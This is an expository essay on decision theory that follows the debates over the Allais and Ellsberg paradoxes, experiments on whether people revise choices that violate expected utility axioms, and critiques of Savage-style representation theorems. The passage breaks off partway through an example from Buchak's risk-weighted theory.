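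Allais offered two reasons for choosing Gambles 1 and 4. A very prudent person may value the certainty of Gamble 1 for its own sake, yet sensibly choose the larger prize when neither gamble is certain. He also thought that the chances in a lottery can complement one another. In Gamble 1, eleven chances in a hundred of $500,000 complete a guarantee, but in Gamble 3 the other 89 chances pay nothing. If he was right, Savage went wrong at the second step, when he set aside tickets 12 to 100.

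Mongin thinks these reasons show at most that a rational person is permitted to choose Gambles 1 and 4. Allais sometimes made the stronger claim that obeying expected utility could be irrational for a very prudent person. To support this, he would have needed to find people who followed, and were prepared to defend, a general rule that required his pair of choices.

Allais tried to collect evidence in 1952 by sending a long questionnaire to selected correspondents and giving a shorter version to his seminar in Paris. He analyzed about a hundred sets of answers but didn't publish the results until 1979, when he reported that 46% had violated expected utility in the famous example. He had picked the respondents because he already considered them rational, so the figure can't show that rational people in general agreed with him.

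### From an argument about reason to a finding about behavior

For about fifteen years, decision theorists treated the example as a curiosity. By the late 1970s several experiments had reproduced it. In most of them, between 27% and 42% of subjects violated expected utility. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found violations in 61% of subjects by choosing the numbers carefully. Their subjects first chose between 2,400 shekels for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500. In the first choice 82% took the certain sum, and in the second 83% took the chance of 2,500.

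These results helped motivate new models of behavior, including Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, but they had less effect on views about how people should choose. As Dietrich and colleagues point out, Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that the departures from expected utility in their model led to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They expected people who noticed the inconsistency to correct their choices.

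Five years earlier, Tversky and Paul Slovic had tested whether people accept Savage's principle after hearing the case for it. Mongin describes the later paper as a dramatic change of mind for Tversky, because it used the example only as evidence about behavior. He connects the change to the earlier study's conflicting results, which left Slovic and Tversky unsure what to conclude.

### Experiments on persuasion

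Kenneth MacCrimmon ran the first of these experiments, published in 1968. His 38 subjects were business people, and he presented the choices as investments whose returns depended on a ball drawn from an urn. About 40% at first violated the axiom. He then showed them two written answers, supposedly from other participants, one defending the axiom and the other defending Allais's choices, and had them pick one and explain why. They moved towards the axiom in the last stage, when he interviewed them in person. Mongin notes that the interview makes the result hard to interpret, because a subject may take something intended as a clarification as an argument.

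In 1974, Slovic and Tversky ran a study without the interview. They gave Allais's gambles to 29 people, and 59% made Allais's choices, Gambles 1 and 4. Those people then read an argument for the sure-thing principle by a fictional Dr. S, while the rest read an argument for Allais's choices by a fictional Dr. A. When everyone chose again, most people in both groups kept their original choices. Dr. A was slightly more persuasive, but the sample was too small for the difference to mean much, and the choices were hypothetical.

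A second experiment by the same pair had 39 new subjects rate the two arguments before choosing. Their ratings tended to favor Allais's argument, but their choices mostly fitted expected utility, so people can follow an axiom without being convinced by it. MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found something similar in 1979, when they asked 19 people to rate general rules of choice from 0 to 10. Ten had made choices that fitted the expected utility rules perfectly in problems like Allais's, but on average these ten rated those rules lower than a rule of preferring certainty.

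Economists at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated the test of Dr. S and Dr. A with 147 subjects and real money. Each subject made 32 choices, and the experimenters paid out one of them, drawn at random. Before reading any argument, 60 subjects violated the sure-thing principle. Afterwards, 61 did, about 41% both times.

Many people switched, although the total barely changed. Of the 60 who started by violating the principle, 32 switched to respecting it after reading the case for it. Of the 87 who started by respecting it, 31 switched to Allais's choices after reading the case for those, and two switched to the opposite violation, taking the risky gamble first and the safe one second. The two kinds of violation were about equally common at the start, but by the end 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 made the opposite ones.

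The experimenters concluded that Allais's argument was more persuasive, since 31 people switched from following the principle to making Allais's choices and only 16 switched the other way. But more people read Allais's argument. It persuaded 36% of its readers, while the argument for the principle persuaded 53%. Nobody read a defense of the opposite violation, which partly explains why it became rare. The experiment also had no group that chose again without reading an argument, so we can't tell how many people would have switched anyway.

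### Choosing the rule before the gamble

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people whether they wanted a rule to govern their choices between lotteries, which were represented by colored circles. If someone selected transitivity, for example, and her other choices implied that she should take A rather than C, the rule would select A for her. Without the rule, she would make that choice herself.

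The experiment covered six axioms, including independence and branch independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle for lotteries. It also included six reversed versions, such as a rule that picks C over A for someone who chose A over B and B over C. People selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time, so they were not simply accepting every rule they were shown.

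Participants then chose between lotteries and often broke the rules they had selected. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict, they could change the lottery choice, give up the rule, do some of both, or change nothing. They changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they kept both the choices and the rule. For the rule closest to Savage's, 83% selected it, and three-quarters of them broke it. Of those who broke it, 34% changed their choices and 16% gave up the rule.

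Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards. The people who kept both the rule and the choices that violated it are a problem for this conclusion. They may not have understood the conflict, may not have cared about it, or may have liked the rule in general but wanted an exception. In 2026, researchers in Grenoble reanalyzed the data axiom by axiom and ran a new experiment with 451 participants on a different axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the axioms, but found no evidence that people regard violations of independence or branch independence as mistakes.

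### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in what subjects see before they reconsider. In Osnabrück, subjects who had followed the sure-thing principle read an argument for violating it, stated in terms of the gambles they had just faced. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects saw the axioms as patterns of colored circles and were given no argument for violating them. A rule that looks sensible in that form can look much less so when following it means giving up a guaranteed prize. The absurd reversed rules may also have made the axioms look better by comparison.

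The studies also differ in who gets to reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed conflicts only to people who had selected an axiom and then broken it. People who had rejected the axiom from the start had no conflict to reconcile, and Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't prompt those who had obeyed it to reconsider. This design can detect people moving towards an axiom they like, but not people who first obey an axiom and then deliberately violate it, as 31 of the Osnabrück subjects did.

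Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed several of these features at once. They left out the reversed rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and let everyone revise every decision. They also chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the axioms, such as this pair:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
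| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but A gives a 42% chance of €9 and B only a 38% chance. Judged by the chances of each prize, A is better. But in the last column, someone who picks A gets nothing and would have had €30 with B. She might choose B to avoid regretting that.

The results were very different from Nielsen and Rehbeck's. Depending on the axiom, between about 40% and more than 80% of people selected it at the start. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person later corrected the choices and ended up endorsing the axiom, and intentional if the person kept the violation and did not endorse the axiom. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. Of the roughly half of subjects they could classify, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% violated at least one intentionally.

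Herweg and colleagues changed so much at once that their experiment can't show which change mattered most, but it does show that the share of mistakes depends heavily on the design. A 2025 follow-up by the Osnabrück team again found, according to its summary, that people often kept their violations. When people repeat or revise earlier choices without hearing any argument, studies tend to find that they move towards expected utility. Perhaps people notice inconsistencies when they think again, but are more likely to keep one if they hear a good reason for it.

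None of these experiments tested experts. Their subjects were mostly students, along with MacCrimmon's business people, and they first encountered the arguments in a short session. Savage had worked on his axioms for years, knew what he would lose by giving one up, and could think about Allais's gambles for as long as he liked. The experiments show that both arguments can persuade people who have no theory to defend, but they can't show whether Savage would have reversed his choice if the axiom had not been his own.

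### Gilboa's test

The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010 that behavior is rational for a person if she does not want to change it after someone has explained it to her. If she regrets her choice once she hears the analysis, it was irrational by her own standards. If most people would feel such regret, Gilboa thinks it reasonable to "preach" the classical theory, because doing so helps people make decisions that they themselves consider better.

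By this test, Savage's first choice between Gambles 3 and 4 was irrational for Savage, and Allais's choices were rational for Allais. The 31 Osnabrück subjects who switched to Allais's choices had also been irrational by their own standards when they obeyed the principle, because they wanted to change after seeing the case for violating it. Dietrich and colleagues think Savage would have denied that such reactions could show the principle itself to be wrong. He compared it to a rule of logic, and people's failure to accept a rule of logic does not show that the rule is wrong.

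A more practical weakness is that the test does not distinguish a considered refusal from a failure to understand. Gilboa acknowledges that someone who keeps choosing Gambles 1 and 4 because she did not follow the explanation would count as rational. Someone who can't be bothered to reconsider would too. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a person may change her choice to please the experimenter or because she cannot answer an argument she does not believe.

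Mongin suggests a stricter version. Subjects would make some choices, mark which general rules on a list they endorse, and then face new choices. Only those whose final choices fitted the rules they had endorsed would count as rational, so nobody could qualify just by repeating an earlier answer. Vincent Eli ran one experiment along these lines for a 2017 doctoral thesis. Among the subjects who met the experiment's standard of rationality, more endorsed a rule of preferring certainty than a rule based on expected utility.

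## Ellsberg's urns and the experts who would not correct themselves

Savage changed one of his choices among Allais's gambles and called his original choice an error. In February 1958 he faced another example, from Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist at Harvard. His choices again violated the sure-thing principle, but according to Ellsberg, Savage kept them after thinking them over.

### Thirty red balls and sixty others

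The urn in Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You will draw one ball at random. You choose between Bets I and II, and separately between Bets III and IV:

| | Red (30) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
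| Bet IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people Ellsberg asked preferred Bet I to Bet II and Bet IV to Bet III, each time choosing the bet whose chance of winning they knew. Bet I has a one in three chance of winning, while the chance for Bet II could be anything from zero to two in three. Bet IV has a two in three chance, while the chance for Bet III could be anything from one in three to certainty.

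Suppose a woman with these preferences gives red, black and yellow the probabilities r, b and y. If she maximizes expected utility, she prefers Bet I to Bet II only if r > b. She prefers Bet IV to Bet III only if b + y > r + y, which means b > r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions, and changing the utility of $100 does not remove the contradiction. The sure-thing principle also rules out this pair of preferences, because yellow pays the same in both bets of each choice.

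Allais had stated the probabilities in his gambles, so only the utilities were in question. Ellsberg's example challenged something more specific to Savage's theory, the claim that a person's probabilities can be recovered from her choices. The choices in his example did not fit any set of probabilities.

Ellsberg called the missing ingredient ambiguity, meaning roughly how little confidence a person's information gives her in any estimate of the chances. He proposed that a cautious person scores each bet by

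ρ × (expected utility on her best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility she considers reasonable),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is her confidence in the estimate. Let $100 have a utility of 6 and nothing a utility of 0. If her best estimate is that the colors are equally likely, Bets I and II both have an expected utility of 2, and Bets III and IV both have 4. In the worst case the four bets have 2, 0, 2 and 4. With ρ = ¼, the scores are 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which gives the common pattern.

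Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage objecting that this counts the bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. His cautious person answers that she would trust the estimate if she were betting pennies, but wants some protection in case it is wrong when more is at stake.

### Who kept their choices

Ellsberg tried his examples on colleagues, including leading decision theorists, and asked them to reconsider in light of the axioms. Samuelson, Gérard Debreu and Robert Schlaifer obeyed the axioms or said they would, so Samuelson's conversion of 1950 to 1952 seems to have held up against a new kind of example. Marschak, who had defended expected utility against Samuelson, violated the axioms "cheerfully, even with gusto", as did Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation.

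Others unhappily kept violating the axioms, deciding to satisfy their preferences and let the axioms satisfy themselves, a phrase Ellsberg took from a July 1950 article by Samuelson. Howard Raiffa, a statistician at Harvard, was drawn to choices that violated the axioms but felt guilty and went back to analyze the problem further. Ellsberg put Savage among those who reconsidered their choices and kept them, and added that he had "been reluctant to try him again".

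Ellsberg's report is weak evidence about any one person. He had an interest in the result, described each theorist's response in a few words, and did not say how many people he had asked. But he named living colleagues in a leading journal, where they could have contradicted him. His report also describes the theorists' choices, not their theories. Marschak could enjoy breaking the axioms in this case and still recommend them in most others, as Ellsberg did.

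### What Savage wrote in private

In March 1962 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, Savage's closest ally on subjective probability, asked him whether he had seen Ellsberg's claim that Savage's answers were inconsistent. Savage replied that he had read the paper and talked with Ellsberg at length. He found Ellsberg intelligent but "quite blind about certain aspects" of the subject, and thought there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say. According to Zappia, Savage did not deny the violation in this or any other surviving letter. He also did not call it an error, though he had done so with Allais's gambles.

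He was not persuaded that Ellsberg had a better theory. In May 1962 he told William Fellner, a Yale economist who had published a similar criticism, that Ellsberg's ideas did not advance his normative purpose. That month Ellsberg sent him his doctoral thesis, which he described as "really a 400-page letter to you, designed to change your mind".

A year later Savage conceded more, writing to Fellner that his assumptions were unsatisfactory in certain ways but "almost the best I know how to propose". He said he already used more realistic assumptions in practice but did not know how to build a mathematical theory on them. When Fellner named the sure-thing principle as the arbitrary assumption, Savage answered that he hoped he "would not be blind to a better system".

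Other letters show that unclear probabilities troubled him apart from Ellsberg's example. In 1961 he told de Finetti that he could judge the likelihood of total war in the near future only with great uncertainty. The two had claimed in print that anyone who acts without definite probabilities risks unnecessary loss, and in 1964 he called that claim "somewhat exaggerated."

The letters of 1963 support Zappia's view that Savage was waiting for better axioms. But it would also have been awkward for him to admit that probabilities can be vague while he was urging statisticians to begin every analysis with a definite probability. Either way, Ellsberg's example did not lead Savage to change his theory or, apparently, his choices, even though the two conflicted.

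### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa published the best-known argument against Ellsberg in the same issue of the journal. Suppose you must choose between two options before tossing a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Bet I | Bet IV |
| Option B | Bet II | Bet III |

You prefer Bet I to Bet II and Bet IV to Bet III, so Option A gives you the bet you prefer however the coin lands. It seems that you should prefer Option A. Now look at the options one color at a time:

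| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | wins on heads | wins on tails | wins on tails |
| Option B | wins on tails | wins on heads | wins on tails |

Whatever the color of the ball, each option has a 50% chance of paying $100, so the unknown proportion of black to yellow no longer matters. You have no reason to prefer Option A to Option B, so Raiffa concludes that something must be wrong with the preferences that led you to favor A.

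Raiffa also used a coin-toss argument with his students, based on a second pair of urns from Ellsberg's paper. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other held 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. The students could pick a color to bet on. A typical student might offer $35 to play with the known urn and $5 to play with the unknown one. Raiffa pointed out that they could toss a coin to pick the color, which would give them an even chance of matching whatever ball was drawn from the unknown urn. By his account, they eventually offered the same amount for both.

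Ellsberg (2001), in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, the published version of his 1962 thesis, agreed that the students were right to raise their offers. But his own subjects could not choose both the urn and the color. Someone who can bet only on red from the unknown urn cannot use a coin to remove the ambiguity. Ellsberg guessed that Raiffa's students would go back to low offers for that bet, though Raiffa had not tested this.

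### Before and after the toss

The options in the first table are harder to dismiss, because there the coin does remove the ambiguity. The statistician John Pratt, who had put a similar case to Ellsberg, asked what would happen after the toss. If you choose Option B and the coin lands heads, you hold Bet II but prefer Bet I, so surely you would pay a dollar to switch. The same would happen on tails, so you could have saved the dollar by choosing Option A.

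Ellsberg replied that he would not pay the dollar. He would be indifferent between the options before the toss, since both offered the same known chance, and he could remain indifferent between the bets afterwards. A bet chosen by a fair coin was worth more to him than the same bet offered for reasons he did not know.

This reply is consistent, but it requires Ellsberg to let Bet III affect how much he values Bet II even after the toss, when he can no longer get Bet III. By then the coin has no further effect, and the urn holds the same balls as before. Pratt assumes that Ellsberg would look at Bet II afresh. Samuelson's argument had also inferred a choice before the toss from preferences after it, and Allais had challenged that step.

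To get from the single bets to the options, Raiffa's argument also needs the principle that if you prefer one bet to a second and a third to a fourth, you should prefer an even chance of the first or third to an even chance of the second or fourth. Ellsberg pointed out that Samuelson had stated the independence axiom in almost these words. Someone who rejects the sure-thing principle because of the urn has little reason to accept such a similar principle for coins. But the argument still shows that she has to give up independence for a fair coin, as well as for balls in unknown proportions, whenever the prizes are bets of this kind.

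### A theory with axioms

Ellsberg left academic work for military analysis soon after finishing the thesis. His formula had no axioms behind it, and Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, think this is probably why it did not catch on. In 1989 the economist David Schmeidler published the first model that allowed Ellsberg's pattern and rested on axioms about preferences. It replaces probabilities with weights that need not add up to one. A patient considering surgery might give success a weight of 0.8 and failure 0.1, with the missing 0.1 reflecting how little she knows.

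In the same year Gilboa and Schmeidler published a simpler model, maxmin expected utility, in which a person considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across those sets. Moscati and Zappia imagine a patient whose two doctors put the chance of successful surgery at 90% and 50%. If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, a patient who follows the model values the surgery at 0.5. For the urn, the model gives the four bets values of 2, 0, 2 and 4, as Ellsberg's formula does when ρ is zero.

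Gilboa and Schmeidler kept the independence axiom only for mixtures with an option that is equally good in every state. They added an axiom that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, a cautious person may value a bet on black and a bet on yellow equally but prefer a coin toss between them, because the toss wins with a known chance of one in three. Raiffa had objected that a coin toss can remove ambiguity. In the new theory, a reasonable person can prefer the toss for that reason.

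### Whether the example needed the theory

Ellsberg's urn could change people's choices without any theory. Savage and Marschak made choices that their own principles forbade, and stood by them. Ellsberg had thought Savage's axioms sound wherever the chances were known, but he began to doubt even that because of an example in Allais's 1953 article, which Allais sent him in late 1961 or early 1962. Ellsberg's own formula agrees with expected utility when nothing is ambiguous, so it could not accommodate the choices in Allais's example. He acknowledged this problem but did not solve it.

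A usable replacement theory mattered more to anyone deciding whether to abandon the axioms. Savage asked for one, and Zappia suggests that the axiom behind Schmeidler's 1989 model is arguably the kind of replacement he wanted. Savage died in 1971, so nobody can say whether he would have accepted it. Axiomatic models multiplied after 1990, but other things had changed too. Moscati and Zappia report that experiments between 1964 and 1979 had shown that Ellsberg's pattern was common and systematic, and that many of the new theorists had never been committed to Savage's view.

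Economists can also use the new models only to explain behavior, such as investors' reluctance to buy unfamiliar shares. Moscati and Zappia say that Savage's theory is still the mainstream view.

### Refusing free information

The strongest later criticism resembles Pratt's. In 2009 Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued in *The ambiguity aversion literature* that if Ellsberg's choices are rational, so is behavior that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or being swayed by sunk costs.

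The urn can produce both. Suppose a woman follows the maxmin rule and plans to take Bet IV over Bet III. Before she commits, someone offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets pay $100. If it is not, she must choose between red and black. Red's chance could be as low as one in three, if there are 60 black balls, and black's could be zero, if there are none. Judging by the worst case, she now picks red, which means taking Bet III.

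She can foresee that if she listens, she will end up with the equivalent of Bet III, whose chance of winning could be as low as one in three. Without listening, she can have Bet IV, which has a known two in three chance. She would therefore pay to avoid hearing true, relevant information that is free. Someone who maximizes expected utility and updates her probabilities in the standard way never has a reason to do this.

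She could avoid the problem by sticking to her plan and picking black. But if yellow had paid nothing, her plan would have been Bet I, and she would have picked red. Once she knows the ball is not yellow, the two situations offer the same prizes with the same chances. So her choice would depend on what she would have won if the ball had been yellow, much as people let money they can't recover affect what they do next. Ellsberg's answer to Pratt also made the choice depend on a prize that could no longer be won.

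In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply published the same year, Siniscalchi argued that such behavior reflects a trade-off that naturally arises under ambiguity. The woman would lose nothing by hearing about the ball if she could first bind herself to Bet IV. She refuses to listen because, without that commitment, the information would lead her to abandon her plan. This makes her refusal understandable, although critics can answer that a good theory of choice should not leave her needing protection from her own later choices.

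Hill (2020) replies differently in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, questioning how the critics test for consistency. Hill argues that a person's plans need to match her later preferences only in the contingencies she envisages, not in every one a theorist can invent. On this account, she turns down free information only when taking it would compromise other information she had expected to receive. The woman with the urn had not expected an announcement about yellow when she formed her plan, so her change of preference would not count as breaking it.

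The critics did not withdraw their objection, but they granted that the new theories pointed to a real problem. In *Rejoinder*, their response to the replies, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) credited Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Truman Bewley with exposing important weaknesses in the foundations of economics and game theory. They agreed that the standard approach does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one.

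## What representation theorems persuaded people of

Savage told Fellner that he hoped not to be blind to a better system than his own, meaning a better set of axioms and a proof of what follows from them. His 1954 proof is the best-known representation theorem. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility, or some rival quantity. Many decision theorists have offered these theorems as the reason to maximize expected utility, but the step from the mathematics to that advice has proved hard to defend.

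### How Savage derived probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in each lottery as given and derived utilities from a person's preferences. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that Savage derived probabilities and utilities together, starting only from a person's preferences among acts.

To find out whether a woman thinks rain tomorrow is more likely than a win for her football team, we let her choose between $100 if it rains and $100 if the team wins. If she prefers the first, she thinks rain is more likely. One of Savage's axioms requires her to make the same choice for any other attractive prize, so that the choice reflects her beliefs and not her taste for $100.

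Putting a number on her probability of rain takes more work. Suppose she thinks all 256 possible results of eight coin tosses are equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on a list of 76 of these results, but would rather bet on a list of 77 than on rain, her probability of rain is between 76/256 and 77/256, or about 30%. Longer series of tosses narrow the range towards a single figure. Once every event has a probability, each act amounts to a lottery, and we can find her utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

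According to the theorem, if her preferences obey the axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u, such that she prefers act f to act g if and only if

Σ P(s)u(f(s)) > Σ P(s)u(g(s)),

where the sums run over the states s. (With infinitely many states, an integral may replace the sum.) As in the earlier theorem, only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary.

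### Axioms of reason and axioms for the proof

Savage needed seven axioms. In *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, Suppes (1956) separated rationality axioms, which any reflective person should satisfy, from structure axioms, which limit the situations the theory covers. He counted five of Savage's seven as rationality axioms, including a consistent ordering of all acts, the sure-thing principle and the condition about prizes.

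The other two are structure axioms. One excludes the case of a person who is indifferent among all outcomes. The other requires that we can divide the states of the world very finely, as the coin tosses do, and it implies that there are infinitely many states. Suppes gave the example of a bread distributor who must order tonight for tomorrow, when rain would keep shoppers at home. His profits would be:

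| | 700 loaves | 800 loaves | 900 loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $21.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 |
| No rain | $21.00 | $24.00 | $26.50 |

Someone with three options and two possible states of the weather can't satisfy Savage's axiom or the similar one in Suppes's own theory. Suppes was reluctant to call such a person irrational for having too few options. Savage answered that anyone can bring in a coin they believe to be fair, but Suppes thought it misleading to define the states of the world using a coin that has no bearing on the weather.

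Savage wanted to base probability on choices, but his proof also needs preferences about acts that nobody could perform. In one of his examples, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and wonders whether a sixth is rotten. The theory requires the cook to rank an act that produces a six-egg omelet in every state, including the state in which the sixth egg is rotten. Suppes could not imagine any behavior that would show someone had chosen this act.

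### The argument from theorem to norm

The usual argument for maximizing expected utility has three steps:

1. Rational preferences obey the axioms.
2. We can represent anyone whose preferences obey the axioms as maximizing expected utility.
3. Therefore, rational people maximize expected utility.

Allais and Ellsberg attacked the first step by rejecting the sure-thing principle. The structure axioms raise a separate problem, because the bread distributor violates one without making any mistake. A defender can reply that the distributor's preferences need only be extendable to a richer set that obeys all the axioms. This demand is reasonable, but it no longer guarantees unique probabilities. If the distributor cares only about expected profit and orders 900 loaves, we learn only that he puts the chance of rain below five in nine.

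Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, adds that the axioms exclude some hard cases without resolving them. If utility has no upper limit, the coin game that troubled Nicolaus Bernoulli can have infinite expected utility. The standard axioms, or slightly more general versions, rule this out by requiring utility to have a limit, but they don't justify any particular limit.

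The second step is a theorem, so nobody disputes it, but the third step does not follow. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that we can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, although it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do so, but he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences still obey the axioms, we would derive his old probabilities and utilities from them, although those no longer describe his mind.

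Meacham and Weisberg briefly mention a more ordinary case, which is harder to dismiss as impossible. Suppose a man thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, but his roof leaks, so every euro is worth twice as much to him if it rains. He will bet the same way as someone who gives rain a probability of two-thirds and values money the same in any weather. Savage's theorem assumes that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state, so it yields a probability of two-thirds for rain. This misrepresents the man's beliefs, even though they are coherent and he maximizes expected utility.

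The argument therefore also needs the premise that if a unique pair of probability and utility functions represents someone's preferences, those functions describe her actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg call this premise Representation Accuracy and argue that there is no good evidence for it as a claim about psychology. Experiments show that people regularly violate the axioms, and we can't study the minds of people who never do.

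### Whether the theorem defines belief and desire

The best reply is that Representation Accuracy is true by definition. On this view, giving rain a probability of 30% just means having certain preferences among bets, and utilities summarize those preferences too. Holmes would still have his old beliefs after the blow, because he would still act on them. Easwaran describes a view like this as the orthodox interpretation of the theorems. The view also explains what differences between utilities mean, which had puzzled economists such as Baumol.

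But if utilities and probabilities summarize preferences, as in this reply, everyone who has them already maximizes expected utility, so there is no point in advising them to do it. People who violate the axioms have no such numbers to consult. The woman deciding whether to take an umbrella could not use her probability of rain to work out what to prefer, because she would need those preferences before she could have the probability.

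A defender can answer that the advice is to obey the axioms, and that the theorem describes what obeying them amounts to. Meacham and Weisberg object that the theorem is then superfluous, since the argument began by assuming that we should obey the axioms. They are right about the logic, but the theorem can still be useful. Checking a thousand preferences against seven axioms is hard. Someone who settles on one set of probabilities and one set of utilities, and then calculates expected utilities from them, knows that her preferences will be consistent, and that may be all an economist or a business adviser needs.

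The definition also fits our ordinary idea of belief badly. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would sooner leave the room than brush one off a desk. Their choice suggests a fear of harm, but what they say and remember suggests otherwise. Many people will also drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. If we explained this by assigning a higher utility to ten dollars saved on groceries, we could explain every bias the same way, and nobody could ever fail to maximize utility.

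Moscati reports that there is still no consensus on whether the utilities and probabilities in expected utility theory correspond to anything in the mind. Shafer's *Savage Revisited* (1986) avoids the question by treating an expected utility analysis as an argument that compares a decision to a gamble in a pure game of chance. The comparison may be convincing for some decisions and not others, and no theorem can establish in advance which decisions those are.

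### Other numbers for the same preferences

Even someone who wants to define beliefs in terms of preferences has to choose among definitions. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that if preferences can be represented with probabilities, they can also be represented with degrees of belief that are not probabilities. Savage's theorem gives unique degrees of belief only if we insist on a representation that uses probabilities and expected utility.

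Meacham and Weisberg give an example that replaces each of a person's probabilities p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 become 0, 2 and 8. The new numbers keep the same order but do not obey the laws of probability. If we also change her decision rule so that it converts them back to probabilities before calculating, she makes the same choices. We could therefore describe her as having probabilistic beliefs and maximizing expected utility, or as having non-probabilistic beliefs and following another rule.

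The philosopher David Christensen responded by adding the norm that if you are more confident of one event than of another, you should prefer to stake a prize on the first. But the strange numbers also satisfy this norm, because they keep the events in the same order. Zynda treated as real only what all the representations share, which is roughly a person's ranking of events by likelihood. The laws of probability then reduce to rules about order. For example, someone who thinks rain more likely than snow should also think "rain or a third event" more likely than "snow or the third event", provided the third event cannot happen together with either.

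This position is consistent, but it leaves out facts that seem real. The gap between 0.5 and 0.75 is larger than the gap between 0.75 and 0.9, but on the other scale the first gap is a third the size of the second. If only the order is real, there is no difference between thinking one event much more likely than another and thinking it slightly more likely. Meacham and Weisberg argue that we need such differences to explain why some choices take longer than others, or how strongly a piece of evidence should affect a belief.

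### Doing without the theorem

Easwaran argues in the reverse direction, taking probabilities and utilities as given and asking what someone who has them ought to prefer. He starts from a weak form of dominance, that an act is better if it gives a better outcome in every state. He then adds rules about when two acts are equally good. The most important is that a loss in one event exactly balances an equal gain in another event with the same probability.

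Suppose a gamble on a fair coin gives a utility of 10 on heads and 2 on tails, and the alternative gives 5 either way. By the balancing rule, moving 4 from heads to tails produces an equally good act, which gives 6 either way. That act beats the alternative in both states, so the original gamble is also better than the alternative. With rules like this, Easwaran recovers the verdicts of expected utility theory and shows that they never contradict one another.

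This argument doesn't require that a representation match someone's mind or that the person have preferences about impossible omelets. But it doesn't avoid the dispute over risk, because a cautious woman may deny that gaining 4 in the better case makes up for losing 4 in the worse one. Easwaran doesn't claim to have a decisive argument against the orthodox approach, and he suggests that a modified version of his theory might accommodate her.

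### Theorems for rival theories

Several incompatible decision theories have representation theorems, so a theorem alone cannot justify a theory. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published what became the standard version of evidential decision theory, in which a person ranks propositions, including those about her own acts, by how welcome they would be as news. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its representation theorem. The theorem's most distinctive axiom applies to two propositions that cannot both be true. If she would rather learn the first than the second, then learning only that one or the other is true should rank in between.

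Bolker's theorem often doesn't determine a unique set of probabilities. If there are limits to how good and how bad things can be, different probabilities can fit the same preferences, and they may even differ on which of two events is more likely. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce solved this problem by adding a separate ranking of events by likelihood.

Joyce's theorem covers both evidential and causal decision theory. In both, a person evaluates an act by supposing that she performs it. She treats the act as something she has learned in evidential decision theory, and as something she brings about in causal decision theory. After the theorem, critics could no longer fault causal theorists for lacking foundations as general as Jeffrey's, but the theorem did not settle whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem.

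### Buchak's theory of risk

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) challenges expected utility on Allais's ground. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, a summary of the book, describes a man who must choose between a dull but stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has four possible results:

| | Failure | Moderate success | Great success | Amazing success |
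|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Utility | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Its expected utility is 4.01, so he should join it. We get the same figure by adding up improvements. He is certain of at least 1. He has an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of a further 1. The total is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

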